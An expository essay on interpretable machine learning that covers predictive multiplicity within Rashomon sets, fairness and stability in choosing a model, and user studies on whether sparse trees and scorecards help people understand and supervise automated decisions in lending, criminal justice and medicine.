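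Two equally accurate models can make their mistakes on different people. A rejected loan applicant can then ask why the lender did not use a model that would have accepted them. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, point out that the lender cannot justify its choice by accuracy, because the other model is just as accurate.

Researchers call this predictive multiplicity and usually measure it against a reference model h₀, such as the most accurate one. Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, give the two standard formulas:

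ambiguity = (1/n) Σᵢ maxₕ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

discrepancy = maxₕ (1/n) Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

Here h can be any model in the Rashomon set, and 1[…] is 1 if the two predictions for person i differ and 0 if they agree. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one good model disagrees with the reference. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if the lender replaced the reference with one other good model.

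Suppose a lender tests four trees on ten applicants. All four predict correctly for applicants 5 to 10, and their predictions for applicants 1 to 4 are as follows.

| Applicant | Outcome | Reference tree | Tree B | Tree C | Tree D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | repaid | default | repay | repay | default |
| 2 | defaulted | default | repay | default | repay |
| 3 | repaid | repay | repay | default | repay |
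| 4 | defaulted | repay | repay | repay | default |

Each tree is wrong about two of the ten applicants, so all are 80% accurate. For four applicants, at least one tree disagrees with the reference, so ambiguity is 40%. No tree disagrees with the reference about more than two applicants, so discrepancy is 20%. A third measure is the chance that two randomly chosen trees agree about a randomly chosen applicant, which is 77% here.

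Woźnica and colleagues also report the range of risks that good models predict for one person. The two scorecards for breast lesions in the previous section estimated one patient's risk at 13.8% and 21.9%, so that patient's range is at least 8 percentage points wide.

### A study of recidivism risk in Catalonia

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) measured multiplicity for RisCanvi, a risk score that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. The researchers had records of 17,542 releases and worked out who had returned to prison for a new crime within five years. They fitted scoring systems in which unfavourable facts could never lower the score, and tested these systems on 1,881 people released in 2019, of whom 29% reoffended.

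The scoring systems had a balanced accuracy of 70.0%, compared with 70.7% for CatBoost, the boosted-tree model that outside auditors had recommended, and 55.3% for RisCanvi itself. The researchers then searched for other scoring systems whose training error was within one percentage point of the original systems' error and whose error rates differed as little as possible between groups. They found 78, which assigned quite different points to the same features.

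On average, a pair of the 78 systems agreed about 91% of people. All 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people. For the other 30% or so, more than 500 people, the prediction depended on which system was used. This share is the ambiguity of the collection, though Singh and Castillo don't use that term.

They describe the disagreement as limited, and the average agreement of 91% is well above the lower bound they prove, which is about 54% for 78 models that each misclassify about 35% of people. Most of the conflicts also concern people whose scores are close to the cut-off. Still, the 91% average is less reassuring than it sounds for someone among those 500. The collection contains only models that the search found and that treated groups similarly, so other good models might change the prediction for more people.

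Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the lowest risk that any of the 78 systems assigns, based on the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. This reduced the share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled as risks from 43.0% under a typical single scoring system to 27.8%, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17.0% to 31.1%. In this group, about 200 fewer people were wrongly labelled and about 77 more reoffenders were missed. Each person's score still comes from one readable card, but not everyone is scored with the same card.

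Another response is to have a person review the cases on which the models disagree. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) tested a version of this with language models in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*. Fewer errors went unchecked with several models than with one, but people had to review moderately more cases. Banerjee and colleagues warn that the models can all agree on a wrong prediction.

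Averaging the models would also give everyone the same answer, but the average of 78 scorecards would no longer be sparse. Disagreement between lenders can also be useful because, as Black and colleagues note, if every lender used the same model, an applicant rejected by one would be rejected by all.

### A feature that the tree leaves out may still matter

Suppose a lender records each applicant's total debt and card balance, and the two almost always rise and fall together. A sparse tree needs only one of them. If it splits on debt, a reader may conclude that card balances have nothing to do with default, although an equally good tree could split on card balance instead.

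A similar problem arises with the FICO data, as it did with Breiman's three equations. Parikh reports results for two models from a common test of feature importance, which shuffles one feature's values among the applicants and measures how much worse the model predicts. For boosted trees, shuffling an external risk score raised the loss by 18%. Logistic regression relied most on the share of available credit that applicants were using, and shuffling that feature raised its loss by 23%.

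Model class reliance, introduced in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, extends this test to the whole Rashomon set. It is the range from the lowest to the highest importance that a feature has in any good model:

[ min over R(ε) of importance, max over R(ε) of importance ]

Every good model relies on the feature if the lower end of the range is well above zero, and no good model relies on it much if the upper end is close to zero. In the lender's case, suppose shuffling debt raises the first tree's error by 11 points and leaves the second tree's unchanged, while shuffling the balance raises the second tree's error by 12 points and leaves the first tree's unchanged. The ranges are then 0 to 11 for debt and 0 to 12 for the balance.

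Both ranges start at zero, yet each tree relies on at least one of the two features. This shows only when the analyst shuffles the two together, which gives a range of 11 to 12. Single-feature ranges can therefore make a group of correlated features look optional when the group is essential.

The ranges also depend on the sample, and the Rashomon importance distribution accounts for this. The analyst resamples the data many times, finds the Rashomon set for each new sample, and records how important the feature is in every model. The resulting distribution might show that losing the information in income raises the error by at least 2 points in 85% of good models, averaged over the samples. Parikh describes these estimates as more stable because they average over both the choice of model and the randomness of the sample.

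### Retraining can return a different tree

When a lender refits its model with a new year of data, the best tree may use different features. In *Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated*, Rayegan, Li and Menzies (2026) measured how much models change between runs on 127 software-engineering problems, such as configuring a database to be fast and use little energy. They ran the same tree-based method 20 times on each problem, each time with a different random seed and a different small sample of labelled cases.

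With the default settings, the 20 runs gave similar predictions on only 364 of 12,700 test cases, or 2.9%. Rayegan and colleagues then changed the number of labelled cases, the complexity of the trees and how the method scored splits. Agreement rose to 1,740 cases, or 13.7%, and the quality of the recommendations improved, but the trees' structure varied as much as before.

A lender would probably see less instability. Each run learned from at most 200 labelled cases, and the method made random choices. An exact search makes none, so it returns the same Rashomon set every time given the same data and settings. New data can still have a large effect. Rayegan and colleagues cite an earlier study that fitted a regression to 20 random samples, each containing 66% of the same data set. About half a dozen coefficients were positive in some samples and negative in others.

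Rayegan and colleagues recommend judging stability by predictions, since different trees can give similar advice. That is reasonable for judging the quality of decisions, but people who have to learn and explain the rules also need the rules themselves to stay similar. Frequent changes can also harm the people the model assesses. Singh and Castillo point out that a prisoner who has made progress may see no improvement in their score if the new model gives less weight to the features that improved.

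With the full Rashomon set, the lender can check whether it needs a new tree. Suppose the best tree on the updated data has a penalised loss of 0.255 and the tolerance is 3%, so the limit is about 0.263. If last year's tree has a penalised loss of 0.260 on the same data, it is still in the set and the lender can keep it. The one-standard-error rule may also help. According to *Exhuming nonnegative garrote from oblivion using suitable initial estimates* (2022), Breiman and his co-authors reported that the rule made regression trees less unstable.

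### Is "simplest" a good enough reason?

There may be many trees of the smallest size, and a slightly larger tree may be better in ways that matter more, such as recourse, a rejected person's ability to get a better result next time. Suppose two equally accurate trees have four leaves each, but one checks the age of the applicant's oldest account and the other checks the card balance. Applicants can pay down a balance, but they can only wait for an account to age. Black and colleagues suggest choosing models that rely less on features people can't change. They add that no choice is best for everyone, because a particular applicant might have had an easier way to get approved under another model.

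Fairness can also be a reason to choose a different model. According to Black and colleagues, US lending law in 2022 prohibited lenders from using features such as race and sex. The official commentary also treated a practice that disproportionately affected a protected group as unlawful, unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by less unequal means. An equally accurate model with smaller gaps between groups could be such a means, so Black and colleagues argue that a lender who does not look for one takes a legal risk.

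A lender is unlikely to find that model by accident. According to Singh and Castillo, *Be Intentional About Fairness!* found that a random member of the Rashomon set may discriminate much more than the least discriminatory member. Leaving out sensitive features does not guarantee smaller gaps between groups either, because other features can stand in for them. The 33 COMPAS trees that use neither age nor sex may still have very different error rates for men and women.

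Analysts need to check fairness on new data too. On Singh and Castillo's training data, the ordinary scoring systems had false alarm rates that differed by 30.1 points between groups. On the test data, that gap was only 2.5 points, and the gap in missed reoffenders was 5.9. Searching for fairer models reduced the largest gap on the test data from 5.9 to about 5 points, so most of the apparent problem was absent from the test data even without the search. The training data were unusual because, for the later years, they included only people who had reoffended.

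Simplicity therefore works better as a limit than as a way to rank models. If loan officers can follow any tree with up to seven leaves, a lender can set seven as the maximum and choose among those trees by fairness, recourse and stability. These aims may conflict, since the tree with the smallest gaps between groups may also rely on features applicants can't change. The lender must then decide which aim matters more, and should be able to explain why.

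### Choosing a model for its story

The more criteria an analyst can use, the easier it is to pick a model for the wrong reason. Woźnica and colleagues study x-hacking, choosing a model because its explanation supports the story the analyst prefers. A lender accused of relying on postcodes could search the Rashomon set for a model that appears to rely on income instead.

They measure the opportunity for this with a score:

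1 − (largest share of near-best models that rank the same feature among their top k)

The score is 0.6 if the most widely shared feature is in the top three of 40% of the models. AutoGluon and H2O, two programs that automatically fit many kinds of model, were compared on 28 data sets. With a small tolerance, AutoGluon's score was close to zero on most data sets, while H2O's was higher and varied more. Most of these models were large, so the scores are not estimates for sparse trees.

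A score of zero means that all the models share one important feature, such as income. They may still differ on whether postcode is important, which may be what the analyst wants to hide. Woźnica and colleagues therefore go too far when they interpret a score of zero as meaning that nobody can manipulate the explanation without losing accuracy.

Black and colleagues describe an even harder case, in which two credit models make identical predictions for everyone in the data, but one appears to base its decisions on gender and the other on income and tax payments. A company could use the second model to make a discriminatory pattern look legitimate. Inspecting that model's features would not reveal the problem, so an auditor also has to compare predictions across groups.

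Always choosing the smallest tree would leave less room for this kind of abuse because the analyst would have fewer decisions to make. An analyst who uses other criteria can get some of the same protection by writing them down, in the order they will be applied, before seeing the models, and by reporting how many models passed each filter. For sparse trees, an auditor with the same data and settings can list the Rashomon set again and check whether the chosen tree's features are common in the set or whether the analyst had to search for a rare exception.

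## Do people understand sparse models better?

A loan officer can read a four-leaf tree far faster than a forest of 500 trees, but being able to read a model is only part of understanding it. Researchers have tested several abilities under the name of understanding, and a smaller model may help with some more than others. For a lender, these abilities are:

- predicting the output, such as whether the model will refuse a particular applicant (simulatability)
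- answering other questions about the model, such as whether a higher income would change the result
- noticing when the model is wrong about an applicant
- finding the model plausible enough to accept
- making better lending decisions with the model's help

People can predict a model's output without finding the model believable. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) gives the example of a weather model in which the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones.

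### How far does the working-memory argument reach?

The usual reason for expecting small models to be easier to understand is that working memory, the information a person can keep in mind while using it, is limited. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, cite the psychologist George Miller, who argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items at once. An item can be a familiar unit made of smaller parts. For example, someone who knows the agencies CIA, FBI and NSA can remember the letters CIAFBINSA as three items instead of nine.

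This limit matters most when people have to use a model from memory, such as when a doctor works out a patient's stroke risk at the bedside. With the model on paper, someone following a tree only has to remember their place in it, and someone using a scoring system only has to remember the running total. Using a tree with 20 leaves to assess one applicant may then be no harder than using a tree with five, if the path is as short. People need more memory to answer questions that involve several paths, such as what would change the result.

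So the argument supports short paths more clearly than it supports any particular number of leaves. It also gives no basis for limits like the 50 conditions that Soegeng and colleagues accept. Only experiments can show how much harder an extra leaf or feature makes a model to understand.

### Two features or eight

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest set of experiments. They recruited 3,800 people online for four experiments on apartment prices in New York. In the first, 1,250 people saw descriptions of apartments and estimated what a model would predict. They then saw its prediction and estimated the real price.

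The researchers randomly assigned 998 of these people to one of four versions of the model, which used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, with the formula either visible or hidden. The other 252 had no model. The two formulas were almost equally accurate, and their rounded predictions matched on the ten ordinary apartments in the test, so differences between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

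The visible two-feature model's predictions were easy to calculate by hand. The model added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, then subtracted $260,000. For an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet, it predicted a price of $1,015,000.

People who saw this version predicted the model's output most accurately. The following gaps between that group's average error and the other groups' are inferred from the published test statistics and given in standard deviations of participants' average errors.

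| | Two features | Eight features |
|---|---|---|
| Formula visible | 0 (lowest error) | 1.1 |
| Formula hidden | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Having fewer features helped people a lot when they could see the formula, but only a little when they couldn't. When the model had eight features, people did slightly worse if they could see the formula. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave similar results.

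Being able to predict the model did not lead people to use it better. In both experiments, people with the visible two-feature model moved away from its predictions about as much as people with the hidden eight-feature model did from theirs. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the first experiment to detect a difference of $50,000 between the two groups, so it could have missed a smaller one. On ordinary apartments, people with any version of the model estimated prices better than people without a model, but on average they would have done better still by adopting its predictions.

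In a third experiment, 1,000 new participants first estimated every price without a model. The researchers then measured how far each person moved towards the model's prediction:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 has a weight of 0.5. Again, the weights did not differ significantly between the simplest visible model and the eight-feature hidden one.

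### Seeing the formula can make a mistake harder to notice

A visible formula should help people notice when a model is wrong. To test this, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-feature formula predicts a price of $1,516,000, which is too high because the formula adds the full $350,000 for each bathroom, even when there are few bedrooms.

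People who could see the formula stayed closer to this inflated price than people who couldn't, by about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second. The number of features made no significant difference in the first experiment.

The researchers suggest two causes. The formula may have overloaded people with numbers and made them overlook the odd combination of rooms. People may also have stuck to the figure they had just worked out for the model, which was higher if they could follow the formula. In the third experiment, people studied each apartment before seeing any model, and the gap disappeared, which fits both explanations.

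A fourth experiment, with 800 new participants and only two-feature models, left out the step of predicting the model's output. The gap reappeared, at nearly 0.4 standard deviations, so people sticking to their own earlier figure can't be the whole explanation. The gap was no longer significant when a message warned people about the unusual combination of rooms. The researchers see this as support for the overload explanation, but the message told everyone what they would otherwise have had to notice, so it might have closed the gap whatever the cause.

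These results concern people who judge one case after another. An analyst with time to study the formula is in a better position. The researchers found the weakness by looking at the coefficients, and they point out that this would have been harder with a black-box model.

### Longer rule sets and new concepts

Lage and colleagues tested which ways of lengthening a rule set slow readers down. They wrote rule sets by hand about which meals or medicines suit imaginary aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to choose a suitable item, check a suggested one, or say whether changing one fact would change the answer.

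They recruited 900 people online but kept only those who passed the practice questions, which left between 52 and 70 in each of six experiments. The table shows how each change affected the time people took to answer correctly.

| Change to the rule set | Meals | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.0 s | +1.2 s |
| One more item in each line's conclusion | +1.6 s | +2.4 s |
| One more new concept | +5.9 s | +6.0 s |
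| Concepts written out in place instead of defined separately | −7.9 s | −13.0 s |
| One more appearance of each condition | +0.9 s | +1.9 s |

Going from two lines to ten therefore added eight or nine seconds, while going from one new concept to five added about 24. After correction for the number of tests, the effects of concepts were clear in both versions, those of length in only one, and those of repeated conditions in neither. None of these changes significantly affected accuracy, perhaps because the researchers had told people to put accuracy before speed. The participants who failed the practice questions might also have made more mistakes with longer rules.

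The kind of question affected response time more than several extra lines did. People took roughly 9 to 21 seconds longer to say whether a changed fact would alter the answer than to choose an item.

The result for defined concepts is surprising, since Miller's argument suggests that naming a combination of conditions should make it easier to handle. But Miller's example relies on names people already know, while participants in this experiment had to learn new names and look up what they meant. A loan officer who uses "high debt burden" every day might work faster with the named version, but the experiment did not test concepts that people had time to learn.

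The finding also matters for methods that make trees smaller by putting more into each split. *Literati* (2026) describes trees in which a split can apply a curve to one feature, so one split can replace several ordinary ones. The paper argues that smaller trees are easier to trace by hand. Lage and colleagues found that people were faster with fewer, longer lines than with separate definitions, which is mildly encouraging. But counting only the splits leaves out the extra work of reading each curve.

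### Depth, layout and experience

For decision trees, the number of leaves may matter less than how far down the tree a reader has to go to reach an answer. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues tested this in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (2016), using trees with 3 to 11 leaves that sorted animals into classes such as birds and fish. The 69 participants were students, data-mining researchers and other computing specialists. Of these, 52 answered all 98 questions, and the rest completed only the first task.

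The researchers measured question depth, the number of levels a reader must go down the tree to find the answer. In the easiest task, classifying an animal, going one level deeper significantly increased answer times in 13 of 18 comparisons and perceived difficulty in 16. It didn't affect accuracy, because people got nearly 98% of these questions right. More leaves also made questions slower to answer and harder, but only when the answer was not near the top of the tree.

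Two trees of the same size can therefore require different amounts of work. A balanced tree with eight leaves requires three checks for every applicant. A rule list with eight leaves requires about two on average if half of the remaining applicants leave at each check, although the last few applicants need seven. A leaf penalty is the same for both models. Piltaver and colleagues propose measuring comprehensibility with a weighted sum of leaf depths, which can differ between them.

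Experience mattered too. The hardest task was finding an unusual property in a tree, such as the fact that some birds can't fly. Data-mining experts answered 89% of these questions correctly. Students answered 64% correctly, even though they had all taken a course that covered such methods. Loan officers without that training might do even worse.

A model's form can also affect how well people understand it, even when the content stays the same. Huysmans and colleagues compared three forms in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011). According to Piltaver and colleagues, business students new to all three forms classified cases, checked statements and judged whether two models were equivalent. They did best with decision tables in which every case matches exactly one entry. Fürnkranz and colleagues add that larger models led to slower, less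 accurate and less confident answers, though the pattern was weaker in parts of the study.

### Why longer rules can seem more plausible

People may apply a short rule perfectly and still find it unconvincing. Fürnkranz and colleagues call a model more comprehensible if people make fewer mistakes when applying it, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it. They showed people pairs of rules and asked which was more plausible. Each pair had a short rule and a long one that applied to a similar number of cases. In one pair, the short rule called a mushroom edible because of its smell. The long one gave four reasons, including broad gills and a brown spore print.

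The first experiment collected 1,002 judgments on 158 pairs. The table shows the correlation between rule length and plausibility, measured by Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1 and is positive if people preferred longer rules.

| Subject of the rules | Pairs | Judgments | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edible and poisonous mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 |
| Quality of life in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 |
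| Traffic accidents by country | 80 | 408 | 0.05 |
| Film ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 |

Only the first two correlations were significant. Nowhere did people significantly prefer shorter rules, but the strongest result rests on just ten pairs.

People may prefer longer rules because they misread "and". "Friends and colleagues" usually means everyone in either group, but "and" in a rule covers only people who are both. The researchers repeated the experiment with test questions that screened out people who made this mistake. The preference for longer rules disappeared for cities (−0.03), but for mushrooms it fell only to 0.28.

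Another explanation is that extra details make a description feel more typical. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 85% of people thought that Linda, a fictional woman with a history of activism, was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. She can't be, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Similarly, a loan rule with four familiar warning signs could seem stronger than a rule with one.

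This preference can lead people to favour overfitted rules. In a further experiment on film ratings, Fürnkranz and colleagues told people how often each rule was right and how many films it covered. People favoured rules that were right more often (a correlation of 0.24), but the number of films made no significant difference. Adding conditions to a rule often makes it right more often but leaves it covering far fewer cases, so people may accept a long rule that is accurate only by chance.

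Prior knowledge also affects how much detail people want. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a 1993 study in which medical experts rejected decision-tree rules as too short and preferred a model that showed weights for every feature. They also describe a 2011 experiment by Hiva Allahyari and Niklas Lavesson, in which students found larger models more understandable for employment, a subject they knew, but less understandable for contact lenses, which they didn't. Piltaver and colleagues summarise the same experiment as finding larger models less understandable, so it is weak support for either view.

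### Are interpretable models easier to predict than black boxes?

In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) compared different kinds of model in a study of 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in property. The models predicted whether a student would fail or whether a house would sell for at least $645,000.

Each person saw one interpretable model, either a decision tree with its diagram or a linear regression with its formula. They also saw one black-box model, a random forest, with or without SHAP, a post hoc method that shows how much each feature contributed to a prediction. Everyone got a general account of which features most affected the model's predictions. For each model, they predicted the output for one student or house and named the most important feature overall.

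On average, people did about equally well with interpretable and black-box models. In each profession, the statistics for predicting the output are consistent with 13 of 160 people succeeding with only one kind of model and 20 with only the other. This gap of about four percentage points is too small to distinguish from chance. People in both professions found the interpretable models more confusing.

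The prediction task was probably too easy to show whether people could follow a model. It had only two possible answers, and knowing that first-year grades matter most is often enough to guess whether a student will fail. In the apartment experiments, participants had to give a price, which is much harder to guess without doing the calculation.

Trees did worst when people had to name the most important feature. Among people in education, 78% chose first-year grade after seeing the tree, compared with 94% for the linear regression and 96% for the forest with SHAP. On the housing data, no more than 30 of the 76 people who saw the tree gave the same answer. Bell and colleagues found that people often chose the feature at the top of the tree or one near the bottom, whether or not it was the most important. They acknowledge that the question confused some participants, who answered for the individual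 case instead of the whole model.

The researchers varied the kind of model but not its size, so the study does not rule out an advantage for small models. The models also differed in accuracy. In education, the tree was 82% accurate, while the forest and linear regression were both 87% accurate.

### What a test within one Rashomon set would need

The strongest evidence is that sparsity helps people work out a model's output. They do this more accurately when they can see a formula with few features, and faster when the path through a tree is short. Within the ranges tested, adding new concepts slowed people down more than adding lines did. There is much less evidence that small models help people notice errors or make better decisions, and people sometimes find longer rules more convincing.

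Most of these experiments are several years old. A newer one, the 2025 bike-rental experiment by Rosenberger and colleagues, compared two ways of assigning GAMs to people. Several properties of the models varied together, so the experiment neither confirms nor contradicts the older findings about size.

A lender choosing from a Rashomon set needs to know something more specific, such as whether loan officers can predict, check and use a tree with 4 leaves better than one with 12 that is equally accurate on new cases. The apartment experiments come closest, since their two formulas were almost equally accurate. However, the researchers built the larger formula around the smaller one and mostly used apartments on which the two agreed. Models from a Rashomon set can use entirely different features and disagree about many people.

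An experiment would therefore need several models of each size. With only one of each, people might do better with the smaller model because its features happen to be more familiar. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their study, where bathrooms and floor area may have seemed an odd pair of features to use alone. Participants could also see six facts that the two-feature model ignored, which may have made it look too simple to trust.

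The researchers would also have to define the Rashomon set by loss alone, without a penalty on leaves. With a penalty of 0.02 per leaf, a 12-leaf tree must have an error rate 16 percentage points lower than a four-leaf tree to reach the same objective value. A penalised set would therefore contain few equally accurate trees that differ that much in size.

Finally, the experiment should last long enough for people to learn the model. In a pilot for the third apartment experiment, people who had seen the simplest visible model on earlier apartments began to give estimates close to its predictions before seeing them. The researchers suspect that people had learned the prices per bathroom and per square foot. A loan officer who uses the same seven-leaf tree for months might memorize it, which would be much harder with a tree of 50 leaves.

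## Do sparse models help people supervise automated decisions?

A loan officer who has memorized a seven-leaf decision tree still has to use that knowledge to supervise the automated lender. This involves checking the facts that go into the model, finding rules that make no sense, overriding the model when it is wrong about someone, and explaining rejections to applicants.

A small model could help with each of these. It uses fewer features, so there are fewer entries to check, and an expert can read all its rules before the lender uses it. An officer considering an override can also see which facts the model ignores. If the officer knows that an applicant has just inherited a house, and the tree never checks for property, the officer can tell that the model hasn't taken the inheritance into account. With a black-box model, the officer can't easily tell whether the score already reflects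 it. Finally, the lender can explain a decision to the applicant by showing the path through the small tree.

### Engineers correct the power grid data

In the New York power grid project, readable models were useful mainly because they let engineers help correct the data. According to Scallan's interview, Rudin had first tried a black-box method, but its repair suggestions made no sense. After the switch to simple models and the data corrections, accuracy rose well above that of the black boxes.

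This account comes from the person who did the work, and there was no comparison group. The black-box method ran on the uncorrected data, so the corrections may explain the whole gain. Rudin's 2025 paper makes the narrower claim that complex methods did no better than logistic regression.

The case is good evidence that experts can criticise a model they can read, but weaker evidence that the readable model also has to make the decisions. A team could use a small model to find errors and then train a larger one on the corrected data.

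### Asthma and pneumonia

In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home (Caruana et al., *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, 2015). A neural network was the most accurate, but a rule-learning method trained on the same data produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

The pattern was real, but it arose because hospitals often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did better than average. Sending them home based on the prediction would have removed the care that kept them alive. The researchers could have corrected the neural network for asthma, but they decided against using it because they worried about similar problems that nobody had noticed.

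Caruana and colleagues later fitted an additive model to data on about 14,000 patients and found the asthma effect again. The model used 46 features and some pairs of features, so it was not sparse, but it was readable because each feature had its own curve. Doctors can remove or redraw one curve in such a model without changing the others. A five-item scorecard might have left out asthma, which would have avoided the false rule but also hidden the warning about how the hospitals had treated patients with asthma.

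Here too, nobody gave some doctors the readable model and others the black box to compare how many found the problem. The discovery also depended on medical knowledge, because a reader who knew nothing about asthma could have accepted the rule.

### A wrong answer in a COMPAS questionnaire

Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York with a very good record of rehabilitation, was refused parole in 2016 after receiving a high COMPAS score. As the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler reported in 2017, he found a mistake in one answer on his questionnaire. He couldn't show how much it mattered, because the company that made COMPAS kept the weights secret.

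If each of the questionnaire's 137 items had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 75% of people would have at least one error in their file, compared with about 6% if there were only six items. But each error matters more in a small model. On the breast-lesion card described earlier, wrongly recording the 65-year-old patient as under 60 would remove three points and lower the estimated risk from 13.8% to 6.0%. A doctor could notice that mistake, work out its effect and correct the total within a minute.

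Secrecy was probably a bigger obstacle for Rodríguez than the model's size. In 2018 the company behind COMPAS stated that its risk score uses only six inputs and that most of the other items assess people's needs. If so, the score was already fairly sparse, but he still couldn't check it because the formula was secret. With a published formula, even one with 137 inputs, he could have calculated the effect of the error.

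The Rodríguez case is one person's experience, so we can't use it to estimate how often such errors change a decision. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), a field study by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, gives some evidence about whether staff notice them. It examined a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although they didn't know about the fault. They could look at the family's records themselves, which may have helped them avoid following wrong scores more than seeing the formula would have.

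### A seizure score in hospitals

Some seriously ill patients have seizures that only an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity, can detect. Monitoring every patient for days is expensive. In 2017, Aaron Struck and colleagues published 2HELPS2B, a score meant to help doctors decide which patients to monitor for longer. They derived it from 5,427 recordings with RiskSLIM, the method that searches directly for scorecards with whole-number points.

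| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Any regular or repeating pattern faster than 2 per second | 1 |
| Isolated epileptic discharges | 1 |
| Certain repeating patterns, on one side of the brain or independently on both | 1 |
| Extra sharp, fast or rhythmic activity on top of a repeating pattern | 1 |
| An earlier seizure, or a recent event that looked like one | 1 |
| Brief rhythmic bursts that resemble a short seizure | 2 |

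The formula is close to

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − total))

so a patient with no points has a risk of about 5%, one with two points about 27%, and one with four about 73%. In a validation study published in 2020, Struck and colleagues proposed that an hour of recording is enough for patients who score 0, while those who score 1 need 12 hours and those who score 2 or more need at least 24.

The developers report that hospitals using the score could monitor nearly three times as many patients, and they estimate savings of about $6 million in 2018. These figures come from a non-randomized comparison of practice with and without the score, so other changes in the hospitals could account for part of the difference.

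The measured effect is also about using equipment more efficiently. A black-box model with equally accurate risk estimates might have saved as many hours. The card's advantage is that a doctor can calculate the risk without software and see which finding produced it. Someone must still read the EEG correctly, though, and the card can't reveal a missed discharge.

### When does an override help?

Suppose a model predicts whether loan applicants will repay or default, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Reversing some of its predictions improves the results only if more than half of the reversed predictions were wrong. If the model is correct for 800 of 1,000 applicants and a loan officer reverses 100 predictions at random, about 80 correct predictions become wrong and about 20 wrong ones become right. Accuracy falls from 80% to about 74%.

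To do better, the officer needs information that the model doesn't use. A small tree shows what that information could be and where a reversal is most likely to be justified. A little extra information could be enough to change the decision in a leaf where 45% of past borrowers defaulted, but the officer would need very strong evidence in a leaf where only 5% did.

People often make results worse when they override an algorithm. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied bail decisions and found that about 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% did better, and a rule against all overrides would have stopped them too.

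Judges in Virginia receive a worksheet that estimates the risk of reoffending for people convicted of certain nonviolent crimes, using points that can be added up by hand. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019), Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that the scores influenced sentences but did not detectably reduce imprisonment or reoffending overall. Judges often departed from the recommendations, particularly to be lenient towards young defendants, whom the worksheet rates as high-risk. This leniency could reflect a sensible view that young people deserve less blame, but an evaluation that measured only reoffending would count it as a mistake.

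The other study was a randomised experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, on the Public Safety Assessment, a published bail score with nine factors. Kosuke Imai and colleagues found that giving the judge the score had little overall effect on decisions. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2024), a reanalysis by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues, found no significant improvement in accuracy. It also found that following the score alone would generally have been worse than leaving decisions to the judge, the opposite of the usual result in Angelova and colleagues' bail study.

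The Wisconsin experiment had a proper comparison group, but it compared a readable score with no score. To test whether sparsity improves supervision, researchers would have to give some judges a readable model and others an equally accurate black box, then count the errors each group caught. The apartment-price experiments made a similar comparison online, and people who could see the formula were worse at correcting its large mistake.

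That result is the best evidence for the objection that people may trust a readable model too much. In the same experiments, the difference disappeared when people made their own estimates before seeing the model's. A lender might therefore reduce this risk by asking officers to write down a provisional decision first. This would take time, so it might be practical only for a sample of applications or those near the cut-off.

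### Gaming a published rule

If a lender publishes a decision tree that checks three things, applicants know what to change. Something similar happened with a points-based poverty score that local officials in Colombia used to decide who qualified for social programmes. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) reports that after officials learned the formula, an unusual number of families scored just below the eligibility limit, a pattern absent in earlier years.

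Secrecy is one response, but it would prevent people like Rodríguez from checking their scores. Another is to choose features that are hard to fake, such as bank records of missed payments rather than an applicant's own statement about income. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight estimated how hard it was for people to change different kinds of behaviour and gave less weight to the easy ones. In a field experiment in Kenya, their rules predicted better than ordinary ones when people knew the formula and had a reason to manipulate it.

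Some changes are also welcome. An applicant who pays off a card balance to qualify for a loan may have become a safer borrower. But a predictive model doesn't establish whether paying off the balance causes the risk to fall. The applicant might pay off the card by borrowing the same amount from a relative, and the risk would stay the same.

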